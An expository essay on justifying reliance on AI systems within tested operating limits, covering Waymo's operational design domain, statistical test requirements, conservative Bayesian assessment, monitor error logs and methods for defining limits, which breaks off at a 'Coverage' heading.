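# Trusting AI Systems Within Tested Operating Limits

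## What it means to trust a system within stated limits

Developers and regulators often accept an AI system for some conditions of use and not for others. A driverless taxi may carry passengers in one city but not in the next, and a program that reads chest scans may have clearance for adults but not for children. These stated conditions are the system's *operating limits*. They exist because nobody can test a system in every possible situation, so testers try it in some, and the approval confines it to those or similar ones. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by engineers. Engineers therefore cannot easily predict from the design alone how the system will behave somewhere new, so trust in it depends heavily on the tests and the limits based on them.

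### A driverless taxi and its conditions

Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, works under limits of this kind in California. Under its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), the cars may use freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks, whatever the speed limit, at any hour, in rain and in fog. They must stay inside a mapped area and may not operate driverless when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved the current limits in November 2025. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the DMV grants a permit only if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury.

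The combined claim is roughly that these cars drive themselves without unreasonable risk inside the mapped area and away from widespread snow and ice. This is a *conditional claim*, a claim that a system meets a stated standard as long as stated conditions hold. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, lists what the evidence for such a claim should establish: what the system can do, under which conditions, to what standard, on what evidence, and which changes require reassessment.

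The system here is Waymo's driving software on two vehicle models, the Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai. The vehicle model matters because different sensors or brakes can change what the software can do and how much harm it can cause. The conditions are the roads, weather, hours and map already described.

The legal standard does not specify a number, and other regulators have set different standards. UN News (2026) reports that a new United Nations regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. The same test record might satisfy one of these standards and fail the other. Waymo says that it completes "a thorough validation process" before it starts driverless service in any new area and continues to monitor performance afterwards, but its statement describes the validation process only in outline.

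A claim that a system can be trusted within stated limits can stop applying for several reasons. Waymo has designed its cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a safe stop, if they meet conditions outside their limits. Waymo needs the DMV's approval before it can serve a larger area. The claim can also lapse without any visible failure. After a software update, a sensor recalibration or the arrival of a new group of users, the old evidence may no longer describe the system or how it is used.

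Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies of safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Conditional claims backed by test results were the most common kind. The standard was often weak because many studies argued that a system was "no worse than" some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was.

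A conditional claim about a system gives no assurance, good or bad, about how it will behave outside the stated conditions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) formalizes this by defining a subset of all possible states of the world for which the system is certified. When the system operates outside that subset, every guarantee that depends on it is void, even if the machine could physically cope. Limits can therefore reflect permission as well as ability. The paper's example is a robot that can navigate a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to enter it at certain hours.

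### Validation, profile and exit

*Validation* means gathering evidence that a system does what its users need in the conditions where they use it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes it from verification, which checks that the builders followed the specification. Brakes that stop a car in the specified distance pass verification, but they fail validation if that distance is too long for a wet road.

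*Full validation* would require evidence covering every condition the system could meet, which is not achieved in practice. Ten features of a scene with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations, and a camera image has far more than ten features. The National Academies committee notes that nobody can collect every image paired with every reading from a car's laser sensors. Safety therefore depends on assuming that the system responds smoothly, so that its response to an input between two training examples lies between its responses to those examples. Some learning methods do not reliably behave that way. Operating limits reduce the number of possible inputs, often enormously, but far more remain than any test set can cover, and new kinds of object or vehicle can still appear within the limits.

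The limits also leave out how often each kind of situation occurs in use, which is called the *operational profile*. A change in this profile can change a system's error rate even when every case stays within the limits. In an invented example, a scan reader errs on 1% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. Its overall error rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by the share of each kind of case. At a hospital where rare cases make up 5% of patients, that comes to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.95%. At a hospital where they make up 30%, it comes to 6.7%. The mechanism is familiar. Learning methods tend to gain accuracy on common cases by losing it on rare ones, and the committee describes imaging systems that have this problem when they move from a university hospital to one with a different mix of patients.

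An *exit* is the moment a system in use passes outside its operating limits. This can happen because the system moves, as when a car leaves its mapped area, or because conditions change around it, as when snow starts to settle during a trip.

### What different fields call the limits

Engineers met this problem long before machine learning, and each field has its own vocabulary.

| Field | Name for the limits | What it mainly bounds |
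|---|---|---|
| Automated driving | Operational design domain (ODD) | The surroundings: roads, weather, time of day, traffic |
| Medical devices | Intended use | The purpose, the patients and the people who operate the device |
| Aircraft | Flight envelope | The machine's own state: speed, altitude, load |
| Chemical prediction models | Applicability domain | The input, by its likeness to the compounds behind the model |

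Limits differ in how easily a system can detect that it has crossed them. An aircraft's instruments can measure airspeed directly, but a diagnostic program may have no way to detect that a doctor is using it for a purpose its maker never intended. AI agents can also have limits on what they may do, rather than on the conditions they may operate in. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that can run only pre-approved tools.

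The term from driving, operational design domain (ODD), has spread furthest beyond its original field. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) treats the ODD as the starting point for AI in aviation as well as in cars. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the usual definition from the engineering body SAE International, which describes the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". A company can design a car for heavy rain and never test it in heavy rain, so an entry in the ODD only states what the company intended until somebody supplies evidence that the car works in those conditions.

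### Trust as belief in a contract

Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, proposes that trust has four parts: A trusts B to do X in context C. Kearns gives the example of lending a car to a friend who had earned a US licence in a quiet suburb. The friend then drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Afterwards the friend could still drive the car alone near home, but drove in the city only with Kearns in the passenger seat. "Do you trust your friend to drive?" has no good answer here because it doesn't specify the context.

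Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, apply a similar idea to machines, which they call *contractual trust*. A contract here is any behaviour that a person expects of a system, such as giving correct answers or treating two groups alike, and a system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the system when they believe it can keep the contract and accept the risk of being wrong, so there is no trust when nothing is at stake. The contract includes its context. A medical classifier may do well on samples like those in its training set and badly on samples with unusual features, though the task looks the same to the user.

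People can also trust a good system for bad reasons. On this account, trust is *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether trust would fall if someone made the system worse at keeping the contract. Someone who trusts a program because its screen looks polished would keep trusting it after its predictions got worse, so that trust is unwarranted even while the program works well. The same is true of a taxi passenger who trusts the car because the ride is smooth and would still trust it after a faulty software update.

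Few users can inspect a system's inner workings, so they mostly have to base their trust on tests. Jacovi and colleagues call this trust in the evaluation scheme and name three assumptions behind it. The test data must accurately represent the relevant situations. Those situations must not change much over time. And the measure must be one that a system passes if and only if it can keep the contract.

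Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, defines the contract mathematically as a distribution of data, a set of tasks, and a success test that returns 1 or 0. Trustworthiness is then the probability P(success = 1 | B), where B is all the available evidence about how the system behaves. Unlike in the earlier account, trustworthiness is a matter of degree and depends on the evidence, so a regulator with a year of driving logs and a passenger with none may reasonably assign different probabilities to the same car. Shen also objects to modelling trust in machines on trust between people, since a program has no intentions to judge. That dispute has little bearing on operating limits, because both accounts require a stated contract.

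Shen's version helps explain what limits are for. If testers can draw many samples from the contract's distribution, they can estimate the success rate directly, and the estimate becomes more precise as they add samples. Otherwise, they have to infer the rate from other data and tasks, which is much less reliable. Limiting a system to places and uses that testers can sample lets them rely more on direct estimates.

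### The argument for reliance

The case for relying on a system within its limits can now stand as an argument with four premises.

1. Tests show that the system performs adequately inside its operating limits.
2. The limits are specific enough for a person or an instrument to tell whether they hold.
3. The system in use, and the mix of situations it meets, match those in the tests.
4. Either nothing takes the system outside its limits, or someone or something notices the exit in time and brings the system to a safe state.

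Therefore people have good reason to rely on the system inside its limits, to the standard that the tests established.

Engineers already argue in much this way. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, Hawkins asks developers of automated vehicles to define the limits explicitly, then show that the vehicle operates safely within them, detects when conditions fall outside them, and reaches a safe state when that happens. If developers cannot show enough, they may have to narrow the limits further. The third premise states explicitly that testing matches use. The guidance partly covers this by asking for the expected frequency of rare events, such as police traffic stops.

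The conclusion justifies relying on a system only to the degree that its tests support. If the tests support a rate of one serious error in a thousand uses, people may rely on the system to that degree. Whether that rate is tolerable is a separate question, which depends on the consequences of errors. The conclusion has something in common with reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If a premise is false, we lose the reason for thinking the system safe, but this doesn't prove that the system is dangerous.

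Each premise can fail on its own. The first depends on how many tests the testers ran and what they counted as a success. Rare failures take many trials to rule out. A robot that finishes its task by breaking a safety rule looks like a success if the score records only completion, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends counting safe and unsafe successes separately.

The second fails when the wording is vague. "Indoor operation" leaves out almost everything that matters for a robot's operation, and even Waymo's "widespread" snow or ice requires someone to judge how much is widespread. But Hawkins warns that very detailed descriptions can grow too large to handle.

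The third premise requires someone to decide when an updated system still counts as the one that passed. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes that a system remains the same through retraining if it keeps the same function, commitments and level of trustworthiness. If one commitment is "maintain accuracy above 90%", a model that drops to 85% is a different system under this rule. The rule is attractive, but it is too permissive for safety purposes if accuracy is the only commitment, because two models can both score 92% while making mistakes on different patients, and tests of the old model don't show where the new one fails.

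The fourth premise requires a *monitor*, a separate check that runs during use, and a *fallback*, which takes over when the system leaves its limits. Both can fail. The National Academies committee points out that a monitor that relies on machine learning to recognise fog will sometimes get it wrong. Stopping is also not safe everywhere. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion, arguing that halted cars could block streets and trolley tracks, and cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's stated limits cover roads, speed, weather, time of day and area, but do not mention power cuts. Researchers have paid this premise the least attention. In the review by Lee and colleagues, no more than a tenth of the studies tied their safety claims to monitoring in use and to what should happen as a result.

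## How much testing a safety claim needs

The argument for relying on a system within its operating limits rests on the premise that tests show it performs adequately there. Whether tests can show this depends mainly on how rare failures must be. About 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the system fails less than once in 100 uses. A claim that it fails less than once in a billion uses needs about three billion trials without a failure.

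### The test-count formula

Suppose a system fails on each use with the same probability, p, and testers draw their tests at random from the situations it meets in use. It passes any one test with probability 1 − p. If the results are independent of each other, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers who want confidence c that the failure rate is below p need enough tests that a system failing at rate p would pass them all with a probability of only 1 − c:

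(1 − p)^n = 1 − c, so n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. At 95% confidence, ln(1 − c) is ln 0.05, or about −3, so n is about 3/p. For p = 1 in 10,000, this gives about 30,000 tests without a failure; the exact number is 29,956. At 99% confidence, about 46,000 are needed. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that engineers ran a test of that size on the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England.

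The 95% means that a system worse than the claim would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe enough. To work out that chance, an assessor also needs an estimate, made before the tests, of how likely the system was to be safe enough.

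A good system can also fail the test. One that fails on average once in 100,000 uses is ten times better than the claim requires, yet it has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests. Testers can plan to allow one failure, but they then need about 47,000 tests to support the same claim.

The formula assumes that tests are drawn at random from the demands the system will meet in operation, which is often the hardest assumption to satisfy. Engineers tested the Sizewell B software intensively before the plant received its licence, but the tests did not represent operational demands, so the results gave no direct estimate of the software's reliability. Littlewood reports that experts weighed all the evidence and accepted a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands instead of the original one in 10,000. A review of the whole plant's safety case found that the weaker figure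 was good enough.

Tests may also not be independent of each other. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that makes several mistakes in a row after a sudden change in driving conditions. Thirty thousand camera frames from one afternoon's drive are far from equivalent to 30,000 independent tests. The system must also stay the same throughout testing. After a software fix, Littlewood's cautious rule is to count only the failure-free operation since the fix.

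### Very rare failures

Some safety requirements are far stricter than one in 10,000. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a civil aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which adds to the risk.

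Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such a requirement for a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. The system runs for an average of about 10 billion hours before it fails, so testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once. A single failure gives only a crude estimate of the rate. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement, by the formula above, the 10,000 units would have to run for about 340 years without a failure.

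To get round this, engineers have tracked the failure rate as programmers fix bugs and projected the trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years of running to find. Later bugs take longer to find because those that cause frequent failures appear early and the rest appear rarely. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the system's average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

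Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority answer. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, then at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. In practice, they do not fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Testing may not reveal the problem. Butler and Finelli give a case in which the versions fail together a thousand times more often than independence predicts, yet testers could run them for a century and probably never see a joint failure.

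The obstacle is smaller for programs that make few decisions, because testers can run through those decisions much faster than they arise in real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing to the same standard would take 1.3 years for a program that receives one input a day and needs a tenth of a second to test on each. Flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, so testing them this way saves no time.

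Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior opinion about it. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should give the system a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify 90% confidence in only the next 111. The probability falls to one half when t equals t₀, so the observer would have to see a billion hours without a failure before giving the system an even chance of surviving another billion.

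They also asked how much other evidence could add. If a development method has produced a good enough system on all ten of its previous projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put its chance of doing so on the next project at 11 in 12, far below the confidence required in aviation. A proof that covers a whole region of inputs is stronger, but it applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one. Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but in their view not enough.

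Cheap computing has since relaxed one of these constraints. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that simulation now allows far more tests. The remaining doubt is about the simulator and the method used to decide whether each result was correct. They also rejected the fixed limit on the reliability that testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, which other writers had attributed to them. The limit depends on the system and the testing budget.

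### Miles for driverless cars

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to support three claims at 95% confidence. They used the 2013 rates of death, injury and crashes on US roads as benchmarks.

| Event, with its rate per 100 million miles | Miles without the event, to show a rate no higher | Miles to measure the rate to within 20% | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
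|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09) | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries (77) | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes (190) | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

The test-count formula gives the figure of 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any known in 2016, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes many more miles, especially if the improvement is small. It would take 11 billion miles if they caused 20% fewer deaths, and 215 billion if they caused 5% fewer.

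These figures are somewhat low because Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known and fixed. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. The table also shows why developers prefer to report crashes and injuries. A fleet's record can provide strong evidence about minor crashes while providing almost none about deaths. A low rate of minor crashes does not establish a low death rate unless the two rates rise and fall together.

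### What narrower limits change

For a given p and c, a system with narrow operating limits needs as many tests as one with broad limits, because the formula has no term for the size or variety of the conditions. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is about as informative in a large country as in a small one. A taxi company that wants to claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 trips needs about 30,000 trips without a failure, whether it serves one suburb or a continent.

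Narrower limits help mainly by excluding hard conditions. Suppose a driving system fails on one in 500 trips in rain at night, which make up 5% of all trips, and on one in 100,000 other trips. Its overall failure rate is about 1.1 in 10,000, and it has only a 4% chance of completing 30,000 test trips without a failure. If the company excludes rain at night, the failure rate falls to one in 100,000 and the chance of completing the same number of test trips without a failure rises to 74%.

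Operating limits also make the remaining conditions more uniform. In a random sample of 30,000 trips, a condition that makes up 1% of use appears in only about 300. If all 300 go well, they support a claim of less than one failure in 100 for that condition, which is a hundred times weaker than the overall claim. The overall average can therefore hide a serious weakness, which matters if someone uses the system mostly in that condition. When all the conditions inside the limits are about equally difficult, the average describes each of them reasonably well.

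A regulator may instead ask the company to support the full claim in each condition separately. Twenty conditions at 30,000 tests each require 600,000 tests, and narrowing the limits to five conditions cuts the total to 150,000. Narrower limits save tests here only because the company makes fewer claims, each of which still needs 30,000 tests.

Operating limits can also raise or lower the appropriate p. Zhao and colleagues point out that vehicles for farms or industrial sites may have less demanding safety targets. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 miles, for example, takes only about 3,000 miles without a failure. Kalra and Paddock used national death rates but note that vehicles with restricted operation need a different human benchmark. If a company keeps its cars to roads where human drivers cause half as many deaths per mile, the cars must match that lower rate, which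 doubles the required test distance from 275 million miles to 550 million.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it, such as simulation results or experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine this evidence with test results. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, then uses the test results to update those probabilities. The updated probabilities are called the *posterior*.

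Nobody has enough evidence to justify a complete prior. People often choose one for mathematical convenience, and when the data contain few or no failures, the arbitrary details of that choice can decide the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, avoids this problem by requiring much less than a complete prior. Zhao and colleagues extended it to records that include some failures.

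The assessor first states only the beliefs that the evidence can support. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that the system meets its engineering goal of at most one failure in a million, but have no opinion about what the failure rate is if the system misses that goal. Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the safety claim after the test results are taken into account.

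Suppose the claim is again a failure rate below p = 1 in 10,000, and the tests produce no failures. The least favourable prior then has a simple form. It puts the 90% exactly at the goal, ε, because of all the rates that meet the goal this one makes a clean record least likely. It puts the other 10% just above p, because of all the rates that break the claim these are the hardest for a clean record to rule out. After n tests without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least

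0.9(1 − ε)^n / [0.9(1 − ε)^n + 0.1(1 − p)^n]

The assessor's confidence reaches 95% after about 7,500 tests, a quarter of what the test-count formula requires. If the assessor had started out only 10% confident that the system met the goal, reaching 95% would take about 52,000 tests.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars, with the engineering goal of making them 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars meet that goal needs 69 million miles without a death to claim that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million is in between.

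The result therefore depends heavily on the prior belief. The method ensures that the calculation from that belief is sound, but it cannot check whether the 90% was reasonable, so the belief needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of this evidence could come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that only stops the car, because engineers can verify these by established methods. Littlewood and Strigini were more sceptical in 1993, when they found little evidence behind most claims for development methods.

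It does prevent some kinds of overconfidence. With these beliefs, no amount of failure-free testing can support a claim better than the engineering goal, because the assessor gave no reason to expect anything better. It also requires much more testing than the classical method once failures occur. To show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, the assessor with 90% initial confidence needs about 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion by the classical method.

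Salako and Zhao found that if an assessor doubts that the tests are independent, a long run without failures can eventually reduce confidence in the system. When successes tend to come in streaks, a very long streak is weaker evidence of a low failure rate, because an unreliable system could also produce one during a stretch of easy conditions. They advise assessors to check before testing that their initial confidence is high enough, because otherwise even a perfect record will eventually lower it.

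### Building confidence in stages

Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in about six weeks. But a company with that many driverless cars on public roads has already deployed a large fleet, so most of the evidence that would justify the fleet comes after deployment.

A developer can deal with this by starting small and using the record of each stage to justify the next. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this *confidence bootstrapping* and formalized it in 2022. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how it works. Before each stage, the assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a minimum probability that the fleet will operate without failure for a limited period ahead. The policy for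 enlarging the fleet depends on that figure. Safe operation then raises the figure for later periods, and keeping the early fleet small limits the harm if the initial confidence was misplaced.

The guarantee depends heavily on what the assessor believes before testing. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car has no fault capable of causing a fatal crash, and has no opinion about how dangerous the car is if it does have one. Before any driving, the guaranteed chance of completing a first stage without a fatal crash is only 90%. If that stage goes well, the guaranteed chance for a second stage of the same length is about 97%, even under the least favourable prior. For Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts with no opinion, it would be 50%.

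*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that Bishop and colleagues consider such bootstrapping inevitable and offer their method as a way to limit the risk while it goes on. It does seem inevitable for any system whose required failure rate is too low to test in advance. But the first passengers and the people around them bear a risk that the developer cannot yet measure well. The calculation also assumes that the cars and their conditions stay the same from one stage to the next, whereas companies often enlarge a fleet by sending it to new places.

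### What a failure log leaves out

All of these calculations start from a record of successes and failures, and that record may be too coarse. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad studied this problem for a monitor in a driverless car that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor raises a false alarm when it stops a safe manoeuvre, and makes a miss when it allows a dangerous one. Some logs record only that an error occurred, not which kind. An assessor with such a log might still expect conservative Bayesian inference to give a suitably cautious answer.

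Ignoring the type of error makes no difference until the monitor makes its first error. In one case, the assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor errs at most about once in nine billion classifications, and believes that neither kind of error can be rarer than one in 10^15. The monitor completes about 900 billion classifications without an error, then makes an error, and the assessor's confidence falls below the required 95%. Restoring it takes about 10 billion more error-free classifications if the assessor ignores the type of error, but about 10 trillion if the assessor takes it into account. If the assessor starts with a weaker belief, which sets a minimum only for the two error rates combined, no amount of further error-free operation restores 95% confidence.

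A good monitor could meet its target while making almost no misses, so that nearly all of its rare errors are false alarms. If good monitors behave this way, a single miss is strong evidence that this monitor is a bad one that has been lucky so far. An analysis that counts misses and false alarms together cannot account for this possibility, so its "conservative" answer may be far too optimistic.

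The thousandfold gap is a worst case, because it comes from the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's beliefs. Salako and Muhammad also chose the numbers for illustration, without linking them to actual crash rates. But an assessor uses this method to plan for the worst case, and the coarse log defeats that purpose. Salako and Muhammad suggest that an assessor who has only a coarse log repeat the calculation for every possible combination of error types and use the lowest result. With two errors of unknown type, that means checking two misses, two false alarms, and one of each.

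Better logs would avoid the problem, although errors can be hard to classify. Engineers can usually tell from what happened next whether a monitor was right to allow a manoeuvre, but when it brakes, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. They have to simulate what would have happened without braking, so the log needs to keep the sensor data from just before each decision, along with the software version and the driving conditions.

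## How operating limits are set

The second premise in the argument for reliance is that the limits are specific enough for a person or an instrument to tell whether they are met. Usually, either experts list the conditions that matter and give each a range, or engineers derive the limits from records of past operation. Both methods can produce limits that are easy to check, but it is harder to make sure that the limits specify the conditions that cause the system's errors.

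### Limits written by experts

SAE International's definition of an operational design domain (ODD), in its standard J3016, mentions surroundings, geography, time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) gives a much more detailed taxonomy with three top-level groups.

| Group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that stay in place, including traffic lights | Road type, lanes, junctions, signs, road surface |
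| Environmental conditions | Weather, air, light and data connections | Rain, snow, wind, airborne particles, illumination |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Other road users, the vehicle itself |

Developers can include a condition in the operating limits, exclude it, or make it depend on another. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), the British specification that preceded the ISO standard, gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at up to 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain.

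Under the British specification, a developer who lists a broad category is claiming that the system works in every case the category covers. Listing "motorways", for example, includes motorways with and without active traffic management. This gives developers a reason to be specific. The specification also uses measurable units, such as millimetres of rain per hour. Someone with a rain gauge can check whether rainfall is above a limit of 5 mm an hour, but there is no similar way to check Waymo's limit on "widespread" snow.

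Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* sets out five steps for turning a general idea of the limits into a usable dataset. The steps are designed to fit the European aviation regulator's objectives for machine learning. The developer first describes the intended conditions in plain language, then picks out the dimensions, such as road type and weather. The developer next draws up a formal list of scenarios, each combining the vehicle's movement, the movement of others and the surroundings, and applies logical rules to remove combinations that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway. Finally, the developer compares the scenarios with the available data, discards data that fits none of them, and collects more where a scenario has too little.

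ISO distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions a system is designed for, from the *target operational domain*, the place where people want to use it. ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD will cover everything that can happen there. The standard does not cover how to test each condition or how to monitor it during use.

### Limits for a weld inspector

Railways have had their own ODD specification since 2025. One of its stated purposes is to work out which sensors or data a system needs to detect that it has left its limits. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom recommend the specification for AI on trains. Their example, however, comes from a car factory, where a program checks photographs of welds on car bodies for defects. Experts there set limits on the image's brightness and rotation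 (up to 30 degrees either way) and on the part's displacement (up to 5 mm).

Confiance AI's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, a 2025 competition to build such a program for the carmaker Renault, gives more detail. Brightness must be between 60 and 140 lumens, and the 5 mm of displacement corresponds to about 100 pixels. If an image is outside the limits, the program should output "unknown" and a human inspector looks at the image.

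These limits have several problems. One is given in lumens, which measure the output of a light source, not the brightness of an image. Blur has no numerical limit. The competition rules and the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's later *Renault Welding inspection* both allow only 10 degrees of rotation. The tests in Confiance AI's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* rotate images by up to 30 degrees but shift them by no more than 20 pixels across and 20 down. They cover three times the rotation that the rules permit but only about a fifth of the displacement, so a program could pass them and still fail on a weld that is 3 mm out of place.

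Engineers could instead set each limit at the point where the program's errors become unacceptable. The protocol assigns a cost to each outcome: 3,000 for passing a defective weld, 0.4 for passing a sound one, 26.4 for catching a defect, and, for welds sent to the inspector as "unknown", 41 if defective and 20 if sound. In the competition data, 500 of 22,851 welds were defective, or about 2.2%. At these costs, if the program raises no false alarms, sending every weld to the inspector is cheaper only when the program misses more than about 30% of defects. On cost alone, the rotation limit would go at the angle where the program starts to miss that many. But the Foundation requires that a defective weld must never pass, which would put the limit much lower. Engineers can measure how the error rate changes with the angle, but somebody still has to decide which error rate is acceptable.

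### Limits derived from records

Experts often find it hard to say how operating conditions depend on each other. For example, a safe landing speed varies with weather and visibility in complicated ways. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, proposes a five-step method for deriving such relationships from data.

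1. Collect records of operation and label each one as inside or outside the limits. Set aside some of the inside records for step 5.
2. Merge records that differ by less than the instruments can resolve, so that a long stay in one state does not count as extra evidence.
3. Centre a bell-shaped function, called a *kernel*, on each remaining inside record. For a single condition such as altitude, record xᵢ gives a new value x the score αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2w²), which is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The width w is larger where records are close together and smaller where they are isolated.
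4. Combine the scores from all N kernels into α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x))…(1 − α_N(x)). Two kernels that each give 0.5 together give 0.75. If a record labelled as outside scores above a chosen ceiling, shrink the kernels that contribute most to its score until it no longer does.
5. Use the records set aside in step 1 to choose the score above which a condition counts as inside. With 999 such records and a tolerance of 10% for wrongly excluding valid conditions, the threshold is the 100th lowest of their scores.

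The method assumes that the labels are correct and that, near any one record, the conditions vary independently. The 10% tolerance also holds only if future conditions come from the same source as the records.

The researchers first tried the method on artificial problems with known limits. They measured overlap, the area shared by the true and derived regions divided by the area covered by either. With 1,000 records from a banana-shaped region, the kernels scored 0.78. The *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the records, scored 0.34 because it fills in hollows that contain no records. Two standard statistical methods were slightly better than the kernels at ranking points as inside or outside. The researchers prefer kernels because the same records always produce the same limits and every record known to be outside the limits stays outside them.

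The method was then applied to 622,110 recorded states from an aircraft collision-avoidance system that handles vertical manoeuvres. Over 99% of the test conditions it accepted were inside the system's known limits. But it accepted only 59% of the conditions inside those limits, and only 46% for a companion system that handles horizontal manoeuvres, because the records did not cover large parts of the permitted range. The 10% tolerance did not prevent this because it applies only to conditions like those in the records.

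In another test, the researchers excluded the region where two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of test points from this region, and the kernels accepted 4%. When they added records from the region that were known to be outside the limits, the kernels accepted 0.6%.

The method did worse with five conditions. With 1,000 records and a fixed threshold of 0.5, it accepted 86% of the points outside the true limits. This happened because many distant kernels each add a little to the score. A hundred kernels that each give 0.01 together give 0.63, which is above the threshold. Choosing the threshold as in step 5 largely corrected this, and the method then rejected at least 93% of outside points in the artificial problems where the researchers tried it. However, the ISO taxonomy has many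 more than five conditions.

More fundamentally, the method finds where records are dense, which may not be where the system is safe. If a fleet often drives too fast in fog, the derived limits will include fast driving in fog. They will also exclude safe conditions that nobody recorded. The researchers therefore treat the result as one piece of evidence in a safety case and do not want it to replace expert judgement.

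### Coverage

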